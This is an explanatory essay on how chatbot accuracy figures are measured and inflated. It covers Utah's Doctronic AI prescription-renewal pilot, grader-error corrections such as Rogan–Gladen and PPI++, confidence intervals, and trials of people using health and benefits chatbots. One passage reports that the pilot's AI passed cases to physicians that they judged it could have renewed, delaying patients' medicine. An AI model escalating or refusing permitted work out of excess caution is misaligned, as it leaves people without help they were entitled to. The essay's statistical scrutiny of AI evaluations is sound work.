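Doctronic used the study when it asked the state of Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Its proposal is part of the contract that the two sides signed in October 2025, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In the proposal, the company cited the 81% and the 99.2% and wrote that the study showed the "tremendous potential and accuracy of our model", although the figures measure agreement. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials said the comparison helped inform their decision to go ahead. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Doctronic also used a figure from the study in public.

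Even a perfect study of urgent care would have been weak evidence about the AI's work in Utah, because the task is also different. The study dealt mostly with new complaints such as sinusitis and influenza. In Utah, the AI decides whether someone can safely continue a drug that a doctor has already prescribed, from a list of about 190 that includes blood thinners and antidepressants. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the label, consults a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician.

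Medical bodies objected soon after the launch in January 2026. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate could do real harm across many patients. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the state had not consulted them and warned that patients who renew without a proper assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that supporters of such systems rely on company-written studies from very different settings. It also feared that busy physicians would approve the system's decisions without properly checking them. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement with reviewers does not by itself establish safety, and asked for independent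 evidence on whether the system misses important problems.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Doctronic's founders argued that the fair comparison is with the present system, in which many patients go without medicine because they can't get a timely renewal. That is a good argument for running a trial, but the 99.2% still doesn't measure how safely the AI renews prescriptions.

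### The pilot's own checks

The contract sets out three phases of checking:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

Accounts of the plan differ. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

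The plan as written avoids partial verification in its first two phases, because physicians check everything. The company must report agreement on both refusals and approvals. In the third phase, the sample will give a fair estimate if it is random, as the state has said it will be, but it will often miss rare unsafe renewals. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 5 of them are unsafe. A random check of 10% has a 59% chance of including none of the five, and a check of 5% has a 77% chance.

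The latest published results cover the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first phase:

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Reviewing physician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% |

Weighted by these shares, overall agreement was about 85%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians who disagreed with a renewal wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Those who disagreed with an escalation thought the AI had been too cautious. Excess caution may delay a patient's medicine but is less likely to cause direct harm than a wrong renewal, and the state welcomed it in a new system.

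Doctronic's figure also rose from 91% to 97% through discrepant analysis. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and the 97% includes every renewal that either physician found appropriate. The second physician therefore overruled about two-thirds of the objections. Fierce Healthcare describes this as expected disagreement between reviewers. But if physicians differ that much, a second physician would probably have objected to some of the approved renewals too, and none of the published figures covers a second review of those. For example, if the second physician had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the AI's renewals.

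Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases and judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to notice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered this gap and examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, lists changes to the pilot that include better requirements for such records and outside validation of the reported data.

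In the same presentation, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark, but the comparison would be stronger evidence if the physicians had questioned the patients themselves and decided before seeing the AI's decisions.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported, on the page for its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It said Doctronic had rated the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Incident reports have the same weakness as complaints about a chatbot, because a patient with a side effect may not connect it with a renewal. The risk ratings cover only disagreements, so they exclude any renewal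 that the AI and the physician both wrongly approved. The office said it was too early for firm conclusions.

Utah has since widened the programme to other companies, including Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In November 2026 it published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" of a medical AI's output. Under the draft, a clinician must assess the specific output before it reaches the patient and have the power to change it (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*). Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or review by a clinician with too little time or information wouldn't count. The second and third phases of Doctronic's plan would therefore not meet the definition, and the company could run them only under a special agreement like the one it already has.

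The draft law is meant to protect each patient, so reviewing only a sample of cases would be inadequate. But a few hundred randomly chosen cases can give a better estimate of accuracy than a review of every case, if independent physicians have time to question the patients and make their own decisions before seeing what the AI recommended.

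## How much do grading errors and chance move the figure?

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A grader passes all 80 but also passes half of the 20 wrong ones, so the deployer reports 90% accuracy. The grader made only ten mistakes, but they all raise the figure, so the reported error rate is 10%, half the true rate.

A grader's passes consist of right answers that it correctly passes and wrong answers that it passes by mistake. For any grader, therefore,

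reported accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

This grader passes all the right answers (a sensitivity of 100%) and fails half the wrong ones (a specificity of 50%), so the formula gives 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%. Solving it for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this grader, the corrected accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.5 − 1), or 80%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*.

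Grading errors can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Suppose an LLM judge passes 90% of right answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). If half of a chatbot's answers are right, the judge passes 60% of them all. If 95% are right, it passes only 87%, because there are far more right answers to fail by mistake than wrong ones to pass. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when true accuracy is 75%. The judge also makes improvements look smaller. A chatbot that improves from 80% to 90% would appear to go from 78% to 84%.

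In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge decided whether the titles that AI models recommended were in a catalogue. Compared with human labels, it made 8 false positive and 16 false negative errors. These partly cancelled out, so the 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

### Estimating the grader's error rates

The correction is only as good as the sensitivity and specificity that go into it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV tests from 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94% and its specificity at 97%, and correcting with those values lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.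 With no false positives among the 32, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1%. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) was 3.7 percentage points, more than the 2.4% estimate.

Prevalence can't be negative, so a negative result means that the error rates don't fit the observed result. In the catalogue study, the judge's specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue fell below zero. The formula can also give more than 100%. If a grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 30% passed 96% of a chatbot's answers, the corrected accuracy would be 104%.

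Most of a good chatbot's answers are right, so the figure depends more on the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) than on its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). If true accuracy is 90%, failing 5% of the right answers lowers the figure by 4.5 points, while passing 5% of the wrong ones raises it by only half a point. Specificity mattered most in the HIV survey because most of the women were healthy.

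### Correcting an LLM judge

To estimate an LLM judge's error rates, people grade some of the same answers, which form a calibration set. Oumi's hand check of 25 AI Overviews was an attempt at this, though a very small one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges and added a 95% confidence interval. A method for calculating such intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Apart from small adjustments, theirs extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected figure, and the square of the standard error is

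[*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *g* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *w*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *r* is the judge's pass rate on *n* answers, *t* is the corrected accuracy, and *s* and *c* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *g* right and *w* wrong answers in the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues tested this by simulating a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The judge graded 1,000 answers, and they estimated its error rates from a calibration set of 200. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where its mistakes roughly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which was the intended rate.

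The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and choose the better one. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, predicted the human choices, and a tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. Correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but their widths averaged 18 to 27 percentage points.

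A deployer that has paid people to grade a calibration set could also report the results of that grading. Suppose people grade a random 200 of a chatbot's answers and find 180 right. A judge passes 171 of those 180 and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 70%. It then passes 1,770 of another 2,000 answers that no person has graded.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
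|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 88.5% | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 90% | ±5.8 points |
| The 200 human grades alone | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| Human grades, adjusted using the judge | 90% | ±3.4 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval only because it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Here, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than human grading alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, but on an easier benchmark the corrected judge was more precise than human grading alone.

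The last row uses PPI++, an improved version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the accuracy people found in the 200 answers. If the judge passes a larger share of the other 2,000 than of those 200, the 200 were probably a little worse than average, so the method raises the estimate by part of the difference, about half in this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail grades in large samples, this is as precise as any standard method can be. When a simulated judge had a sensitivity and specificity of only 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

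Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each calibration set had about 41 to 49 votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and two equivalent methods. With Rogan–Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. The usual formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the human votes alone, so judges this weak added little or nothing.

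PPI++ requires the human-graded answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. The older correction, Rogan–Gladen, requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same for both sets of answers, which is an important advantage when a deployer's calibration set is old or staff deliberately added many wrong answers to it. Lee and colleagues simulated such cases by fixing true accuracy at 50% and varying accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

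### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small index greatly magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. Fiedler (2026) demonstrated this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges read a model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer.

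When Mistral Large graded answers to law questions from Google's model Gemma 3, it passed 86% of the right answers but failed only 28% of the wrong ones. Its Youden's index was therefore 0.14.

| Gemma 3's accuracy on law questions | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 33% | – |
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 72% | 69–75% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Gemma 3's answers | 2% | 0–38% |
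| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from another model's answers | 35% | 0–65% |
| PPI++ | 37% | 29–45% |

The uncorrected figure is more than twice the true one. The correction that used the model's own error rates overshot to 2%. At those rates, the judge should have passed about 77% of the test answers, but it passed 72%. Dividing this five-point difference by 0.14 turned it into an error of more than 30 points. The 35% estimate is close to the true figure, but its interval is so wide that this was mostly luck.

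Reusing a grader's error rates is also risky when a deployer compares two chatbots. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Fiedler corrected both scores using the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, which widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

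A deployer could make the same mistake by measuring its judge's error rates on one version of a chatbot and reusing them for the next, which may write longer or more cautious answers. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and checking them separately for each model before comparing models.

Those judges had a hard task because they had no answer key, and a judge with a good one should do better. Some judges are accurate enough for the correction to work well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a Youden's index of 0.84, so the correction magnified errors by only about a fifth. The correction still depends on these rates holding across all 65,704 pairs.

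### Graders who agree

People also make grading mistakes, especially on hard cases. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of industrial vibration recordings, reviewers gave false alarms on 58% of the normal recordings in a blind test of the hardest cases. The researchers assumed a false-alarm rate of 5–10% for clear-cut recordings, so they corrected each group separately. A chatbot evaluator could likewise correct for grading errors separately on simple and difficult questions.

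Evaluators usually report how often graders agreed, since this is easier to measure than how often they were right. Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly every answer passes. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For such graders, the 85.4% agreement in the legal research study would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.19. The study's kappa was 0.77 because its grades fell into three categories and chance agreement was low.

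A low kappa means the grading rules are unclear, the questions have no settled answer, or at least one grader is often wrong. But a high kappa doesn't show that the graders are right. Suppose two graders, like the one at the start of this section, each pass all 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They might pass the same 10 wrong answers, perhaps because both rely on an outdated guidance page, or their mistakes might be unrelated.

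| | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy each grader reports | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after an expert settles disagreements | 90% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The graders are equally accurate in both columns, so kappa here measures only how much their mistakes overlap. Having an expert settle disagreements, as Thomson Reuters did, helps only where the graders' mistakes differ. LLM judges can share mistakes too. In Fiedler's biology test, a second judge also put Gemma 3 more than 11 points behind when it was actually ahead.

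Human graders' errors can be corrected for in the same way as an LLM judge's. An expert with a better reference standard regrades a random sample of passes and fails to estimate the graders' sensitivity and specificity.

### How far chance moves the figure

Even with perfect grading, a test on different questions would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error with every score. If the questions are a random sample, it is

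standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of answers)

Suppose a chatbot gets 760 of 800 answers right, or 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 800), or 0.77 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 93.5% to 96.5%. The corresponding interval for the share of wrong answers is 3.5% to 6.5%, nearly a twofold range. Halving the interval would take four times as many answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for this calculation, most published evaluations omit it.

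The simple formula works badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a chatbot gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to an impossible 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has no width, as though its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For 760 out of 800, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by only about 0.2 percentage points.

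Related questions also widen the interval. If a chatbot misunderstands one user's situation, it may get all of that user's questions wrong, and a missing guidance page can spoil every answer on a topic. Suppose the 800 questions come from 200 users who ask four each. If each user's four answers were always all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 200 independent results, and the interval would be 3 points either way instead of 1.5. For cases in between, statisticians multiply the standard error by

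√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of questions per user and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same user. A correlation of 0.3 gives an interval of about 2.1 points either way.

Miller measured this effect on three published tests. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on a test that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

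Chatbots may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators sometimes ask it repeatedly and average the results. This reduces the variation between attempts but not between questions. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

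Small improvements between versions can easily be due to chance. Suppose a new version gets 760 of 800 questions right and the old one got 752 of the same questions right, a rise of one point. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval of 2.2 points either way for the difference. Miller advises comparing the versions question by question, which is usually more precise. If the new version corrected 16 of the old one's errors but got 8 questions wrong that the old one got right, the interval shrinks to 1.2 points either way, which still includes no improvement.

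These intervals describe how accurate the chatbot would be on all questions of the kind in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is usually narrower, so it would understate the uncertainty about how the chatbot will handle new questions.

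Neither kind of interval accounts for a biased sample or a faulty grading standard. If the grader in the 800-answer test passed every right answer and half the wrong ones, true accuracy would be 90%, well below the interval of 93.5% to 96.5%. Grading 80,000 answers this way would narrow the interval to ±0.15 points, but the reported figure would still be wrong. A larger sample would also narrow the interval around a wrong figure if staff had chosen questions that were too easy.

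### Errors too rare to find

Some errors, such as a dangerous drug dose, matter even if they are very rare, and a test may well find none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is close to *e*^(−*nr*). This falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3. So if a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit for the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Doctors call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons for estimating the risk of complications they haven't yet seen.

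The physicians in Doctronic's pilot check 250 patients' renewals in the first phase. Even if they found no unsafe renewals, this would support only an unsafe-renewal rate below 1.2%. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000, like the one Pieces Technologies made for its medical summaries, a deployer would need to check about 300,000 cases and find no severe errors. If it found one, it would need about 474,000 cases.

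The rule assumes that graders catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a drug trial reports no harm. If graders catch only 30% of severe errors, finding none in 300,000 cases supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 30,000. Supporting the original claim would take a million cases.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 3%. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. An LLM judge often detected such problems, and its notes described suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the check didn't use the judge's scores,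 and failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here, because a check that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0.

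## Does a more accurate chatbot leave its users better informed?

A medical test can be accurate without doing patients any good. A scan that finds every tumour of a certain type doesn't help patients if doctors can't treat that type, or would have given the same treatment anyway. Medical researchers therefore study benefit separately from accuracy. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, which compares how patients fare with and without the test.

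A chatbot's reported accuracy describes its answers, not their effect on the people who read them. To benefit from a right answer, a user has to describe the problem well enough to get one, then understand it, believe it and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which even radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, although the AI alone did better than either group.

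### A trial of health advice

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the three doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

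The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

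| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' responses named one, then about 47% of the control group's did. Across all four groups, about 43% of responses gave the right course of action, compared with 20% for random guessing.

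The scoring may exaggerate the drop from 94.9%. A response counted as right if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more. The question about what to do allowed only one choice, and the drop there was smaller. Participants using GPT-4o scored at least 20 points below the 64.7% it scored alone, but the drop for Llama 3 could have been due to chance.

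In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so in many conversations the model never suggested a condition it would have suggested from the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users left necessary information out of their first message. Only 7 of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One person with gallstone symptoms didn't give the location, severity or frequency of the pain.

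Users were also little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users named at the end, 39% were right.

The models caused some of the failures. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms that in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

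Bean and colleagues tried two ways to predict such problems without recruiting people, and neither worked well. The first was to test models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, where models sometimes scored above 80% even when their users had scored below 20%. The second was to have a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results also did not reliably predict which scenarios real people would get wrong.

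The trial has limits. Participants acted out common illnesses, so they felt none of the fear or pain that might change how someone describes symptoms. The models are also old, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. A model that asked better follow-up questions might get much of the missing information from users.

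Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. The closest study is a Chinese trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople-large language model collaboration in China*, which compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, according to Veeva's listing. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to another registry listing under the same title, but its results don't seem to be public. In Google Research's larger *SymptomAI* study, 13,917 people described their symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot. Comparing the versions can show which interviews best, but not whether people do better with a chatbot than with a web search.

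### An experiment with caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested the effect of accuracy itself by varying it deliberately, whereas the health trial compared three chatbots as they were. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US programme that helps poor households buy food. The control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a prepared chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

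| Accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over no suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 76% | 27 points |

More accurate suggestions helped caseworkers, but the gains levelled off. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was widest when it was more than 90% accurate. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

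Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions. Without help, caseworkers got about 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by roughly two-thirds. A right suggestion raised it by only about 10 points, because there was little room to improve. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right on more than about 83% of easy questions to do more good than harm. On hard questions, a right suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away about 9, so even a chatbot that was right 20% of the time would have helped slightly. These thresholds are rough, especially the one for easy questions, because only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion. But they suggest that the same overall accuracy can help or harm users depending on which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

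Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. More trust would help caseworkers with a perfect chatbot, but would also lead them to accept more errors from a poor one. The researchers suggest quoting the relevant policy in each answer, so that caseworkers can check it, or telling them how accurate the chatbot is overall. The second remedy would be harmful if the accuracy figure were inflated.

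The experiment's results are probably close to the best that such a chatbot could achieve. The questions already contained the relevant facts, experts had vetted the suggestions, and caseworkers didn't have to write any prompts. In the health trial, people had to work out what to tell the chatbot. A real chatbot available to the non-profits' caseworkers scored 85% on a set of the multiple-choice questions but 76% when it had to answer the same questions in free text.

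Members of the public may be no better than caseworkers at judging answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians rated ChatGPT's medical answers as more accurate and less likely to cause harm than two rivals' answers, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally. Many people still act on the answers they get. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. About 48% had followed the advice and 19% had checked it elsewhere. In a larger trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that 75% of participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice. They were no better off for it, so a deployer can't assume that advice helps people because most of them follow it.

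### When the more accurate chatbot does more harm

A plain percentage counts every wrong answer equally. Giving the wrong name for a form lowers a chatbot's accuracy figure as much as giving the wrong deadline for an appeal, though a user may lose a few minutes over the wrong name and a year's benefits over the wrong deadline.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions about benefits. A minor error wastes £5 worth of the user's time, and a serious one loses them £2,000 in payments.

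| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Minor slips | 30 | 95 |
| Serious errors | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of minor slips | £150 | £475 |
| Cost of serious errors | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| Expected harm per answer | £40.15 | £10.48 |

Chatbot A makes half as many mistakes but does almost four times as much harm. The calculation is called severity weighting, and its general form is

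expected harm per answer = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

where *p* is the share of answers with each kind of error and *h* is the average harm that kind does. Plain accuracy is the special case in which every error has the same *h*.

Severity weighting takes more work than counting errors. Someone has to define the kinds of error and set their weights, preferably before seeing the answers, because a deployer could otherwise choose weights that favour its own chatbot. Graders then have to judge what a typical user would do with each wrong answer, which requires knowledge of the users as well as of the law or medicine. An error that everyone would notice does little harm, but a technically right answer may do a lot if its first line is misleading, which is why a tax charity has objected to such answers.

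People will disagree about the weights, but the comparison may not depend on their exact values. Chatbot B does less harm than A as long as a serious error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a minor slip, so an expert who puts the ratio at 50 and one who puts it at 400 would both choose B. Chance is a bigger problem because serious errors are usually rare. If a test of 1,000 answers finds 5 of them, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 2 to 12, which makes the estimate of harm similarly imprecise.

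A deployer that can't decide how to weight errors can at least report serious ones separately. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 888 answers from four chatbots and counted both "problematic" and "unsafe" ones. Claude had the lowest rates, with 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5% unsafe. Llama had the highest problematic rate, at 43.2%, but it and GPT-4o had the same unsafe rate, 13%. Reporting only the problematic rate would have made GPT-4o look safer than Llama.

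The direction of an error can also matter. Bean and colleagues reported separately how often people overestimated and underestimated the urgency of a condition, because overestimating it wastes a doctor's time, while underestimating it may delay treatment for an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases without human users and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Other researchers dispute how far this applies to real use, because the test put the cases in an exam-style format. If emergencies were 2% of a chatbot's questions, underestimating the urgency of half of them would lower its overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

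### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what people would use without it. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to research crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those who had no help, but about as much as those who used Google. A deployer could truthfully report a benefit or no benefit, depending on which comparison it chose. The caseworker experiment compared suggestions with no help, since the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools. Its 27-point gain would probably have been smaller if the control group could have looked up the rules.

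A chatbot that informs people no better than a web search can still be worthwhile if it is quicker. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 UK residents researched political issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, but chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search engine users about 20. A chatbot can do better when the alternative is narrower than a web search. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot from California's official voter guide and found that voters who used it answered in-depth questions better, and were less overconfident, than voters who used a traditional digital guide.

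Many people who use an advice chatbot would otherwise call a helpline. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both services, have graders mark the answers without knowing which service gave them, and count the people who got no answer. Suppose 1,000 people need advice. The helpline answers 600 of them, 95% correctly, and the rest hang up before they get through. The chatbot answers 900, 85% correctly.

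| | Helpline | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 570 | 765 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 135 |
| No answer | 400 | 100 |

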